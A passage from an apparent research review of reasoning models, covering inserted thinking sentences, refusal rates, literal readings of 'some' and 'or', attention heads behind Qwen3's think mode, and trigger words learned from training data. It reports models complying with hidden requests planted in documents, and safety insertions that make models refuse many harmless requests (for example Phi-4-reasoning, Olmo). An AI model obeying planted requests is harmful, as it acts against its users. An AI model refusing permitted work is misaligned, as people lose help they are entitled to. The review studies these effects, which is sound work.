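| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57.6% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 62.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 34.0% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 41.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 34.8% | 50.2% | 46.2% | 66.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2% | 31.4% | 36.2% | 43.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.8% | 53.8% | 48.0% | 57.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 34.2% | 52.8% | 50.4% | 65.8% |

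On average, the thought added 10 points, the reminder 8, and the two together 18, so it is worth using both. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the models' work on the main task changed by less than 1.5 points. Even in the best result, the model still answered a third of the hidden requests, which is far too many for a system that handles untrusted documents. The 7B model's high starting score probably does not reflect good judgement, since a weaker model is also more likely to fail at the hidden request.

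QwQ-32B responded better to the reminder than to the thought on this test, and the same happened when the researchers tried to shorten its reasoning on MATH-500. A thought about not thinking too much shortened QwQ's reasoning by 4%, while a similar request in the prompt shortened it by 12%. For the 14B and 32B distilled models, the thought worked better, shortening the reasoning by about 23% compared with 13% for the request. Since models differ, both the thought and the prompt request are worth trying on a new one.

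### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

For safety, the inserted thought was "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant." On XSTest, which has 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, the distilled Qwen models refused fewer than 20% of the harmful requests without this thought, and more than 40 percentage points more with it. Compliance with the harmless requests fell by less than 2 points for the 14B and 32B models, but by more for the 7B model. QwQ-32B already refused harmful requests more often, and its refusal rate rose by only about 10 points.

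The thought's wording and position both affect refusals. A longer thought instructing the model to check whether the request was dangerous raised the 32B model's refusals of harmful requests by about another 10 points, but it also made the model refuse over 10% more of the harmless ones. On SORRY-Bench, a larger set of harmful requests, placing the thought in the middle or at the end of the reasoning instead of at the start lowered refusals by 10 to 20 points.

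Later tests on other models found larger drawbacks. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested three ways of inserting safety text into the thinking of four models, using 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless requests. The table shows the results of putting a short safety sentence at the start of the thinking block, the method closest to Thinking Intervention.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
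|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.1% → 31.8% | 6.0% → 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 29.4% → 69.3% | 21.2% → 49.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 52.7% → 68.1% | 38.5% → 71.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.5% → 77.5% | 44.9% → 48.8% |

Ri and colleagues conclude that inserted text mainly pushes models towards refusing too much. That describes Phi-4-reasoning well, since it ended up refusing harmless requests more often than harmful ones. The conclusion is a little harsh for Qwen3-8B and Olmo, which both separated the two kinds of request somewhat better. The gap between their refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 7 to 18 points for Qwen3-8B and from 8 to 20 for Olmo. Still, few users would accept the result for Olmo, because it refused almost half of the harmless requests.

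The distilled models on XSTest may have done better because they refused almost nothing at first. A model that complies with nearly everything can become more cautious before it wrongly refuses many harmless requests, whereas Phi-4-reasoning already refused over a third of the harmless requests. This explanation is tentative because the two projects also used different sentences and requests.

Switching thinking on, like inserting safety text, changes how readily a model refuses more than how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each request with thinking on and 32 with it off, and compared the majority outcomes. Between 70% and 97% of requests had the same outcome either way. Where the outcome changed, thinking made Qwen3-8B, Olmo and Phi-4-reasoning comply more often with both harmful and harmless requests, and made gpt-oss-20b refuse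 both more often.

One reason may be that the outcome is usually settled early. The researchers kept only the first part of a thinking trace, sampled eight final responses from it, and measured their disagreement as

4q(1 − q)

where q is the share of responses that refuse. The measure is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. If seven refuse and one complies, q is 0.875 and the measure is about 0.44. With the first 20% of the thinking, the average was below 0.2 for every model. Clear-cut requests would also produce agreement, so this doesn't prove that the early thinking caused the outcome. But it fits the finding that safety sentences work best at the start.

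The opening of a response can change which requests even a base model refuses. Wang and colleagues, whose search for opening cues produced the large gains in mathematics, also tested openings on the Olmo-3-7B base model with XSTest. One opening led the model to refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones, and another made it more selective, much like the fine-tuned versions. Punctuation and spacing also affected refusals. Anyone who can write the opening can also misuse that ability, which gives providers a reason to restrict access.

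### How thinking changes the reading of "some" and "or"

People who hear "Some boys play" normally conclude that not all boys do. In strict logic, "some" can include all, just as "or" can include both. *Entertain, then Cancel* examined which reading models choose by presenting such a statement and asking whether the speaker believes that not all boys play. Yes indicates the everyday reading, and no indicates the literal one.

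Thinking made most models interpret "some" and "or" more literally. In Qwen3-8B, the share of everyday readings fell by 28 percentage points for "some" and 36 for "or". In Qwen3-32B, it fell by 51 and 47 points. Of 40 open-weight reasoning models, 30 became significantly more literal on at least one of the two words. GPT-5 also became more literal, by about 20 points on each word, when the researchers raised its effort from minimal to high. With thinking on, an assistant is therefore more likely to treat "some of the tests failed" as leaving open that all of them did.

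The format of the question affects these results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved towards the everyday reading on yes/no questions, but much of this shift came from a growing tendency to answer yes. When it had three options without yes or no, it moved the other way. For Qwen3-8B, rewording the question so that "no" was the everyday answer also reversed the effect, but with three options its everyday readings of "some" still fell by 34 points. DeepSeek-V4 became less literal about "some" with thinking on, though this result comes only from yes/no questions.

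The models didn't become more literal on every task. With thinking, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 11 points on metaphors and 17.5 points on a set of indirect answers, such as "I've been so bored" in reply to a question about wanting a new challenge.

Cutting off the thinking at different points and asking for an answer shows when the reading changes. Qwen3-8B chose the everyday reading of "some" 36% of the time with no thinking, 52% after 128 tokens and 1% after the full thinking. Its reasoning often began with the everyday reading and then rejected it. On a separate set of test questions, answering after 128 tokens recovered some of the loss, raising accuracy from 1.2% to 20.5%. An instruction in the user's message raised it to only 3.5%.

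#### Starting the thinking with the speaker's intent

The researchers also tried to steer which reading a model chose by putting a sentence at the start of its thinking block. The intent sentence was about what the speaker means to convey. They compared it with a neutral sentence about reasoning carefully step by step and a logic sentence about what the words strictly entail. All three were 26 tokens long, so length can't explain any difference between their results. The table shows how often each model chose the everyday reading.

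| Setting | Qwen3-8B, "some" | Qwen3-8B, "or" | Qwen3-32B, "some" | Qwen3-32B, "or" | Qwen3.5-9B, "some" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 29.5% | 37.4% | 65.4% | 55.6% | 39.7% |
| Thinking on | 0.0% | 1.0% | 15.4% | 8.1% | 1.3% |
| Thinking on, neutral sentence | 2.6% | 1.0% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 11.5% |
| Thinking on, logic sentence | 9.0% | 4.0% | 9.0% | 8.1% | 5.1% |
| Thinking on, intent sentence | 12.8% | 15.2% | 29.5% | 26.3% | 44.9% |

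The intent sentence had the largest effect in every column. The share of the lost everyday readings that it recovered is

(with intent sentence − thinking on) / (thinking off − thinking on)

For "some", the figure is 43% in Qwen3-8B, 28% in Qwen3-32B and 114% in Qwen3.5-9B, where the sentence more than reversed the effect of thinking. Before the experiment, the researchers set a target of at least half, which Qwen3-8B missed.

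The result for "some" in Qwen3-8B is also weak evidence that the inserted sentence's content mattered. The 12.8% is 10 of 78 answers, from three runs of 26 test sentences, and the logic sentence got 7, though it should have made the model more literal, if anything. The larger differences in the other columns are more convincing, but the researchers call these seed experiments preliminary, and a sentence at the start of thinking failed the criteria they had set for a general remedy.

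### Social reasoning with and without thinking

Thinking also has mixed effects on questions about what other people believe or intend. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* compared Qwen3's thinking and non-thinking modes on three tests. HiToM's questions are about beliefs nested up to four levels deep, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a broad range of beliefs, desires and emotions.

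| Model | Mode | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No-think | 55.8% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Think | 48.1% | 64.8% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | No-think | 58.6% | 73.2% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Think | 68.0% | 71.4% | 77.5% |

Thinking helped both models on ToMBench, hurt both on ToMATO, and helped one but hurt the other on HiToM. It also changed which questions they got right. On the deepest HiToM questions, Qwen3-32B solved 58 in both modes, 49 only with thinking and 39 only without it. Some of this disagreement would probably also occur between two runs in the same mode, because the questions are hard.

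The researchers attribute the losses partly to overlong reasoning, but their length limit may have caused some of the losses. Where they could set a limit, they allowed at most 2,048 tokens per response. On HiToM, most of DeepSeek-R1's errors were in long responses of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly where a 2,048-token limit would cut off English text. Capping Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens raised its HiToM score to 70.6%, well above its score in either mode. This fits the researchers' explanation, but it would also happen if the cap left the model room to answer before reaching the limit.

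### Do models follow an inserted thought or only continue it?

The IFEval results are good evidence that models act on inserted thoughts rather than only continuing in the same style, because a program checked only the answers, not the thinking. After a thought about JSON, for example, a model could discuss the format at length and still answer with an ordinary list. The intent sentence also had different effects from equally long control sentences, most clearly in Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-9B, which suggests that content matters.

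The safety sentence is harder to interpret because it contains no rule about refusing. It rephrases the start of a standard safety prompt for Meta's Llama 2 in the first person, so it may work partly because models have seen similar text before refusals. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* compares it with safety prompts, but not with a neutral thought of the same length. A second-person version worked about as well. In one example, the model continued in the second person, writing "You can't comply with this request", then switched back to "I" and planned a refusal.

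Thoughts that models write themselves often have little influence on the final response. Ri and colleagues identified points where the thinking switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. They cut the thinking just before and just after each switch and sampled 100 final responses from each version. Between 71% and 92% of the switches, depending on the model, had no statistically significant effect on how often the model refused. When a switch did have an effect, it was nearly always in the direction the text suggested.

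A model can write down a correct objection and then disregard it. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave models a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number, and one source supported its estimate with an impossibly precise statistic. In the customer-retention scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 questioned the statistic in 15% of its reasoning traces, but still endorsed the source in 65% of those. In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that the precision looked suspicious, then estimated 52–55%, close to that source's 49% and far from the 82% that the others supported. The models wrote these objections themselves, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about thoughts inserted into the thinking block.

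A more direct test would insert a harmless rule that the user never mentioned. In the JSON example, the thought could add that the names should be in alphabetical order. A program could then compare how often the model sorts the names after this thought and after a neutral one of the same length. If the model discusses alphabetical order in its thinking but sorts the names no more often than it does after the neutral thought, it has only continued the inserted text without acting on it.

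## How a few tokens act inside the network

Qwen3's prompts for think and no-think mode differ by four tokens, which influence responses thousands of tokens long. They do so mainly through attention, the part of the network that lets each token draw on earlier ones. Zhu and colleagues blocked attention to the empty thinking block and found that about 5% of Qwen3's attention heads account for most of the block's effect. They also found that reinforcement learning in no-think mode can partly restore think mode.

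### Attention weights and heads

The activations that each layer computes for a token depend partly on its attention heads, which work in parallel. For the current token, each head computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, then adds up information from all of them in those proportions. In the standard design that Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, the output of one head is

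output = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₜxₜ

where aₛ is the weight on token s and xₛ is a vector that the head computes from that token. The weights sum to one, so a head that attends more to one token attends less to the others. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,152 heads in total, and every head computes its own weights.

### Why average attention is weak evidence

Yang and colleagues measured attention to look for the tokens that control Qwen3-8B's mode. For each of the five openings in their accuracy test, they took the attention from the generated tokens to each token in the opening and averaged it over all layers and heads.

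In the four openings that contained "Okay", that word received the most attention. In think mode, it received 3.18 times the average for the other prompt tokens. In no-think mode, the double line break after the closing tag received the most attention, at 5.27 times the average. Mid-Think contains both cues, with ratios of 3.08 for the line break and 2.10 for "Okay". In DASD-4B-Thinking, a model whose reasoning usually begins with "We need", the word "We" took the place of "Okay".

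These patterns fit the accuracy results, but they don't show that the two tokens cause the difference between modes, because line breaks can attract attention whatever their role in the prompt. Sun and colleagues, whose analysis included Qwen3-8B, explain that models often concentrate attention on what researchers call attention sinks, which include the first token and separators such as full stops and line breaks, regardless of their meaning.

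A large weight also doesn't guarantee a large influence, because the head multiplies the weight by the token's vector. For example, a weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.2. Attention sinks often have short vectors, according to *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026). *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes experiments from 2019 in which removing heavily attended tokens often changed little, and removing lightly attended ones sometimes caused severe failures.

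Averaging over heads also hides large differences between them. In Qwen3-8B, 91% of heads put less than 1% of their attention on the empty thinking block, but seven put at least 10% on it, and one put 64%. Yan, Xu and colleagues had already noticed such heads in Qwen3-4B (*When Thinking Backfires*, 2025). When the model received a harmful request, one head attended strongly to the word "assistant" in think mode and to the gap between the two thinking tags in no-think mode.

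### Measuring the distance between the modes

To test for cause, Zhu and colleagues needed a measure of how close the model's internal state is to think mode. They took Qwen3's own no-think responses to 90 AIME problems and had the model read them twice, once after the think-mode prompt and once after the no-think prompt. Because the response text was identical, any difference in activations came from the prompt. They averaged the activations over all response tokens at a middle layer and subtracted one average from the other:

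v = h(think) − h(no-think)

The result, v, is the think direction. If a change to the model moves its no-think activations by δ, the shift along the think direction is

α = (δ · v) / (v · v)

An α of 0 means no movement towards think mode, and an α of 1 means movement equal to the full distance between the modes. (This α has nothing to do with the constant added to attention scores in the experiments on inserted tags.)

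Suppose the activations had only two dimensions, with v = (4, 0) and δ = (2, 3). Then α = 8/16 = 0.5. The 3 units at right angles to v don't affect α, so a model can reach an α of 1 and still differ from think mode in other ways.

The researchers therefore also compared next-token predictions. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to calculate how much of the gap between the two modes' predictions each change closed.

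### Blocking attention to the empty block

Attention knockout sets chosen attention weights to zero and scales up the rest so that they still sum to one. Zhu and colleagues used it to stop the response from attending to the four tokens of the empty block, either in all heads or in selected ones.

| Change to the model in no-think mode | α, Qwen3-8B | Prediction gap closed, Qwen3-8B | α, Qwen3-4B | α, Qwen3-1.7B |
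|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block deleted from the prompt | 1.03 | 93% | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| Attention blocked in all heads | 1.11 | 89% | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| Blocked in the 5% of heads that attend to it most | 0.78 | 72% | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Blocked in a random 5% of heads | 0.03 | 3% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Blocked in the 1% of heads that attend to it most | 0.59 | 53% | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Blocked in a random 1% of heads | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

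Blocking attention in all heads had almost the same effect as deleting the block. In Qwen3-8B, 58 of the 1,152 heads were enough to move the activations 78% of the way to think mode. In the smallest model, the effect is spread more widely across the heads, since the top 1% had little influence.

This is causal evidence because the experiment changed only the attention to the block, while the model's weights, the prompt and the response text stayed the same. The random heads are a fairly weak control, since most of them hardly attended to the block in the first place. But damage to the network alone seems unlikely to bring its predictions so much closer to those of think mode. In an earlier test, extra attention to an inserted end-of-thinking tag helped R1-Distill-14B stop reasoning, which also suggests that attention to such tokens affects behaviour.

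The knockout blocked all four tokens together, so it does not confirm that the line break is the switch. One of Yang and colleagues' formats is evidence against the line break acting alone. The opening they describe as "Okay" without a tag actually began with a double line break, and the model still performed as well as in think mode, whereas the full empty block before "Okay" lowered its accuracy. The closing tag may be the switch, or the line break may matter only after the tag, since its activations can then include information from the tag.

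The experiment also excludes the first token of the response, because the model predicts it at the last token of the block, where the knockout doesn't apply. The modes differ most at this first token. Their predictions diverge by 17 to 20 nats there and by only 0.02 to 0.03 nats per token afterwards, although these small differences add up to 40 to 60 nats over 2,000 tokens. The block evidently affects the whole response, which helps to explain why adding "Okay" after it doesn't fully restore think mode.

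### From activations to written reasoning

In the knockout experiment, the model only read fixed no-think responses, up to 2,048 tokens of each, so the results don't show whether it would have started to reason at length. Zhu and colleagues tested a similar question by steering Qwen3-8B, which means adding a vector to its activations while it writes. They estimated this vector, a think direction, from the model's own responses in think and no-think modes, and added it at layer 18 without changing the weights or the prompt.

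| Amount of the direction added | AIME accuracy | Average tokens | Words like "wait" per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 2,800 | 1.9 |
| Half | 28.9% | 6,200 | 12.4 |
| All | 60.0% | 15,800 | 81.2 |

Pushing the activations towards think mode is therefore enough to produce long and often successful reasoning. The exact accuracy is less certain, because the model answered each problem only once and 24% of responses at full strength reached the 32,768-token limit.

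The heads that attend to the block probably don't do the reasoning. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) traced which heads help solve problems in models with a thinking switch, and found none exclusive to thinking. Turning thinking off activated a broader set of heads, which they interpret as a less efficient way of compensating for the missing reasoning. The two findings are compatible if a few heads detect the mode and many others behave differently as a result.

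### Reinforcement learning in no-think mode

Developers sometimes apply reinforcement learning in no-think mode, hoping for better answers that are still short and cheap. Zhu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 this way on mathematics problems, using GRPO, which scores each response relative to others for the same question. The table compares Qwen3-8B in no-think mode, before and after training, with the original model in think mode.

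| Measure on AIME | No-think, before | No-think, after | Think mode, original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% | 43% | 74% |
| Average tokens | 2,700 | 7,200 | 16,000–18,000 |
| Words like "wait" per response | 1.3 | 13.0 | about 120–130 |
| α | 0 | 0.56 | 1 |

The researchers also used the original model to score how much a response resembled its thinking, by comparing the probability it gave the text after the thinking prompt with the probability it gave the same text after the no-think prompt. In 94% of pairings, a response from the trained model scored higher than an original no-think response.

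Yang and colleagues found a larger effect in January 2026. After their no-think training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME in no-think mode rose from 21.3% to 62.9%, and its average response grew from 4,520 to 13,591 tokens. Accuracy in think mode barely changed, from 71.6% to 72.0%, so the training mostly narrowed the gap between the modes.

Training could still have increased accuracy and length by teaching the model new skills that happen to look like think mode. To test this, Zhu and colleagues multiplied the change that training had made to Qwen3-8B's weights by different factors. At three times the change, accuracy reached 72%, close to the original model's score in think mode, and no multiple they tried exceeded that score.

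The enlarged weight changes also made the model write an end-of-thinking tag, although the prompt had already closed the thinking block and the reward didn't depend on the tag. With the changes tripled, the model wrote the tag in 51% of responses. The original model never wrote it in 1,260 no-think responses. Across all the multiples tested, the tag typically appeared 91% of the way through the response, compared with 92% in think mode. This is strong evidence that training had revived an existing pattern, though normal training wouldn't change the weights nearly this much.

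### Exchanging part of the activations

The most direct test used two versions of Qwen3-8B, the original and the trained one. While one version generated a response, the other processed the same tokens. At every layer except the last, the researchers replaced a small part of the generating model's activations with the corresponding part from the other model.

They exchanged the think subspace, a set of eight directions that separate the think and no-think modes. One is the average difference between activations in the two modes, and the other seven capture most of how that difference varies from token to token. For comparison, they also exchanged the eight directions in which no-think activations vary most, and eight random directions.

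| Writer | Part taken from the other copy | AIME accuracy | Effect on the gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 18.9% | – |
| Trained | None | 41.1% | – |
| Trained | Think subspace | 24.4% | 75% removed |
| Trained | Average difference only | 36.1% | 22% removed |
| Trained | Directions of most variation | 36.1% | 22% removed |
| Trained | Random directions | 41.7% | None removed |
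| Original | Think subspace | 30.0% | 50% transferred |

Restoring the original values in eight of the model's thousands of dimensions removed three quarters of the gain and cut the average response from 7,000 tokens to 4,200. Each row is based on 180 responses, so the 75% is approximate, but the results for the think subspace and the directions of most variation differ by 21 correct answers. Restoring the single average direction removed much less of the gain, so α alone is an incomplete measure of what training changed.

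The shift also passes through heads that attend to the empty block. The researchers replaced the output of one head at a time in the original model with the same head's output from the trained model. Replacing one head in layer 18 reproduced 44% of the shift in α. That head puts 25% of its attention on the block, the second-highest share of any head. The percentages of the shift reproduced by different heads can't be added together, and this test measured activations, not accuracy.

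#### Why the reward favours thinking

The reward depended only on the final answer, so it did not directly encourage more thinking. To find the cause, Zhu and colleagues sampled responses from the original Qwen3-8B and compared correct and wrong ones in groups with equal numbers of correct answers. The correct ones resembled thinking slightly more often, by 1.6 to 5.9 percentage points.

A single training step based on these responses raised α by 0.0075. When the researchers shuffled the scores within each group, α fell by 0.0022. Training seems to move towards think mode because attempts that resemble thinking succeed slightly more often, and the effect accumulates over many steps. The test covers only the first step, so the cause could change later in training.

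### A second audit with another model family

*Thinking Leakage* examined the same effect with a different method. It covered Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B, which is a hybrid model from another developer. It also covered three kinds of no-think training: GRPO, supervised fine-tuning and self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The tests used 120 competition problems, with 16 responses per problem.

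The researchers measured how far training had moved each model along a single think direction at layer 20. They then subtracted that movement while the trained model wrote its responses. The share of the gain that depends on the direction is

λ = (trained − corrected) / (trained − original)

where each term is an accuracy in no-think mode, and "corrected" means after the subtraction. The original Qwen3-8B scored 17.8%, and its best version for each training method gave these results.

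| Training | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, corrected | λ | Repetitive responses, trained → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.2% | 34.9% | 42% | 2.2% → 4.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 41.7% | 26.7% | 63% | 2.4% → 14.2% |
| Self-distillation | 33.1% | 21.0% | 79% | 4.8% → 28.2% |

λ ranged from 42% to 79% across the nine trained versions that had clearly improved and moved towards think mode. Two versions of MiniCPM had moved away from think mode and lost accuracy. Undoing that movement raised their accuracy slightly, whereas general damage from the intervention would be expected to lower it.

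However, the subtraction did some damage by making repetitive text more common. In the table, the versions with the highest λ also have the most repetition, so the ranking of training methods is less reliable than the overall finding. On average, 91% of the accuracy loss remained when the researchers counted only responses that finished normally.

The audit attributes far more of the gain to a single direction than the 22% that Zhu and colleagues found. A difference in procedure could explain this. Zhu and colleagues inserted the values the original model had when it read the trained model's text. That text is more reflective, and the audit found that reflective text alone moves a model's activations towards think mode. The inserted values would then undo only part of the shift, whereas the audit subtracted the full average shift. The two projects also estimated the direction differently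 and trained their models separately.

Both projects suggest that prompt format selects between behaviours held in the same weights, and that later training can change which behaviour a format produces. Users of a fine-tuned Qwen3 therefore can't assume that the empty block suppresses reasoning as well as it did in the original. A higher no-think score also doesn't prove that a model has learned to solve new problems. The gain that remains after these interventions could be new skill, or think-mode behaviour that the chosen directions miss. The extra accuracy may still be useful, since the trained Qwen3-8B used less than half as many tokens as think mode.

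The evidence about specific attention heads comes only from three sizes of Qwen3, and all the experiments that measured accuracy after altering activations used competition mathematics. Yang and colleagues saw a similar change in behaviour outside mathematics. After no-think training on science questions, Qwen3-8B's no-think score on GPQA rose from 37.5% to 47.8%, and its responses became more than three times as long. On tasks where longer reasoning doesn't improve answers, the reward would do less to bring it back during training.

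## Where trigger words get their effect

Attention explains how a few tokens can influence a long response, but not why "Okay" starts reasoning in Qwen3 and "We" doesn't. Wang and colleagues argue that the effect comes from training data in which "Okay" repeatedly precedes reasoning. The word's meaning could also be responsible, since people often say "okay" when they start a task, and the network's design could play a part.

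Olmo-3-7B's mid-training data includes 148,607 synthetic reasoning traces, which are solutions written by other models, and 83% of them open with "Okay". This correlation doesn't establish that the word gets its effect from its frequency in training, because it could be common there simply because its meaning suits the start of a solution. To test for cause, the researchers edited the data and trained the model again.

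### Turning "chicken" into a cue

The experiment had four steps:

1. Wang and colleagues took the version of Olmo-3-7B that had finished pretraining but not yet started mid-training.
2. They prepared three versions of a mid-training mixture of 10 billion tokens. They left the first unedited and changed every "okay" to "chicken" in the second. In the third, they also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," wherever it began a paragraph in a set of short question-and-answer documents.
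3. They trained one copy of the model on each version, with the documents in the same order.
4. They tested each copy with no cue, and with "Okay" or "Chicken" after a full stop and a blank line.

| Mid-training text | MATH-500, no cue | MATH-500, "Okay" | MATH-500, "Chicken" | GSM8K, "Okay" | GSM8K, "Chicken" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 13.8% | 31.9% | 2.4% | 64.4% | 2.2% |
| "Okay" changed to "chicken" | 23.3% | 38.3% | 37.2% | 67.3% | 60.6% |
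| The same, with "Okay" now opening questions | 26.7% | 0.2% | 40.1% | 0.1% | 69.5% |

Training the model on text with the word renamed raised its MATH-500 accuracy on responses beginning with "Chicken" from 2.4% to 37.2%, about the same as with "Okay". When asked to factor ab + 5b + 2a + 10 in a response beginning with "Chicken", the unedited model invented a problem about chicken nuggets. The trained model continued with a comma, restated the task and solved it. It still treated a chicken as a bird when completing sentences about roasting one, so the new effect depended on where the word appeared.

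The scores are low because this run covered only a tenth of Olmo's usual mid-training and the test limited responses to 7,168 tokens. When the researchers repeated the renaming on the full 100 billion tokens, the "Chicken" opening scored 76.9%, compared with 18.2% for the unedited model at the same stage.

The edits also raised accuracy without any cue, from 13.8% to 23.3% with the renaming alone. The edited models began more responses with a solution, but Wang and colleagues didn't establish why. So some of the improvement with "Chicken" may come from the model being better overall. That can't explain all of it, because accuracy with "Chicken" went from well below the uncued score to 14 points above it. In a similar experiment on SmolLM3-3B, a small open model from Hugging Face, accuracy with "Chicken" rose from 1.4% to 25.8% even though accuracy without a cue did not rise.

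### Why deleting "okay" didn't disable it

Removing "okay" from the mid-training data did not remove its effect. The "Okay" opening scored 38.3% with the word deleted from the data and 31.9% without the deletion. This seems to contradict the idea that the effect comes from training data.

The model had probably already learned the association during pretraining. Before any mid-training, "Okay" improved Olmo's accuracy, and the model tended to continue it with ", so I'm not sure". Deleting the word from later data prevents further training on it but doesn't undo what the model has learned. The deletion did reduce the probability of the model writing "Okay" after the prompt and a blank line, from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. This doesn't affect prefilling, which supplies the word so that the model doesn't have to generate it.

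"Okay" did lose its effect when the data paired it with something else. In the third version of the data, "Okay" introduced questions, and accuracy with the "Okay" opening fell to 0.2%. Given the same factoring problem, the model asked for the first step in solving an unrelated equation, answered that question and stopped. The same copy of the model could still solve problems, as it scored 40.1% with the "Chicken" opening.

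Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure with "Alright", which opens 6% of Olmo's traces. Renaming it "Duck" raised accuracy with "Duck" from 4.6% to 35.3%. They then replaced the label "Answer:" with "Alright" in a set of flashcards, and accuracy with "Alright" fell from 37.1% to 6.5%. Accuracy with "Okay", which they had left alone this time, was still 33.7%, so the damage was specific to the word they had paired with different text.

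The deletion result counts against a simpler version of the theory, in which a word works only if it opens many reasoning traces. "Hmm" opens just 13 of Olmo's traces, yet it scored 30.4% on the unedited copy, almost as much as "Okay". The SmolLM3 experiment is stronger evidence because it started before that model's developers had introduced their synthetic reasoning traces. The researchers replaced "Okay" at the start of those traces, so the model had little chance to learn that "Okay" opens them, but the word still worked as well as it did without the edit. Ordinary text in which people say "okay" or "hmm" before thinking aloud may be enough to link these words to the reasoning the model learns later.

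*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model on 50 solutions written by an early version of QwQ. Removing the ten most common reasoning phrases, such as "but wait", from those solutions made little difference to the trained model's performance. A model can evidently learn to reason without these phrases, even though they can later serve as cues.

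### The same word after a different token

In 96% of SmolLM3's mathematical reasoning traces, the opening think tag is followed by "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced this "Okay" with "Chicken", then used "Okay" to introduce questions at the start of paragraphs in other documents. The table shows MATH-500 accuracy when reasoning traces made up 10% of the training tokens.

| Opening | Unedited text | "Okay" renamed in traces | "Okay" also opening questions |
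|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 9.5% | 8.7% | 7.5% |
| Blank line, then "Okay" | 25.1% | 25.9% | 2.4% |
| Blank line, then "Chicken" | 1.4% | 25.8% | 26.1% |
| Think tag, then "Okay" | 24.1% | 24.1% | 25.0% |
| Think tag, then "Chicken" | 11.6% | 23.8% | 24.7% |

The final edit disabled "Okay" as a trigger after a blank line but not after a think tag. In the edited documents, the word introduced questions only at the start of a paragraph, so the model had no basis for predicting a question after a think tag. The word is the same in both places, so a fixed meaning would not easily explain the difference.

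The tag also has some effect of its own. In the unedited model, "Chicken" scored 11.6% after the tag and 1.4% after a blank line, so it is hard to say how much of the 25.0% comes from "Okay" and how much from the tag.

Olmo's base model also responds differently to harmful requests depending on context. It refused 81.9% of them when the response began with "Okay," after a full stop and a blank line, but only 38.3% when a space replaced the full stop and blank line. On two Qwen3 base models, "Okay" after a blank line made refusals less common, so the effect doesn't carry over between models.

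### "Think duck duck goose"

An instruction in the prompt can get its effect the same way an opening word does. Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", a children's game, throughout the 10-billion-token mixture and trained Olmo on the result. They then tested both phrases in the first line of the prompt, with no prefill.

| Instruction | MATH-500, unedited text | MATH-500, edited text | GSM8K, unedited text | GSM8K, edited text |
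|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Think step by step" | 12.2% | 14.9% | 9.5% | 16.0% |
| "Think duck duck goose" | 6.4% | 16.5% | 4.2% | 18.8% |

After the edit, the nonsense phrase worked at least as well as the original phrase, "Think step by step". The original also improved slightly, although the edit had removed it from the data. Some of the nonsense phrase's 10-point gain on MATH-500, perhaps 3 points, may therefore reflect a general improvement. The original phrase presumably kept its effect because, like "Okay", it had appeared in the pretraining data.

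Associations like these can also form without any deliberate edit. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on GSM8K questions, with half the solutions in ordinary language and half in Python. The models became increasingly certain about which kind of solution to write for a given new question when each training question had only one kind, but the choice stayed more balanced when each came with both. The researchers conclude that the models had learned to choose based on incidental features of the question, since nothing in the data explained why one question had code and another prose.

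### Mismatched triggers in finished models

Most developers don't release their training data, so outsiders can't repeat these edits on most models, but they can compare models whose reasoning traces begin differently.

DASD-4B-Thinking is useful here because its reasoning usually begins with "We need". Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) made it by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Instruct on responses from gpt-oss-120b, as they describe in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*. It is therefore a Qwen network that learned its reasoning at this stage from an OpenAI model. Yang and colleagues tried "We" and "Okay" as the opening word in Mid-Think, their format that places a cue after an empty thinking block.

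| Model and format | MATH-500 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DASD-4B, no-think | 82.4% | 2,219 |
| DASD-4B, Mid-Think with "We" | 88.8% | 2,796 |
| DASD-4B, think | 90.8% | 3,516 |
| Qwen3-8B, no-think | 83.2% | 1,013 |
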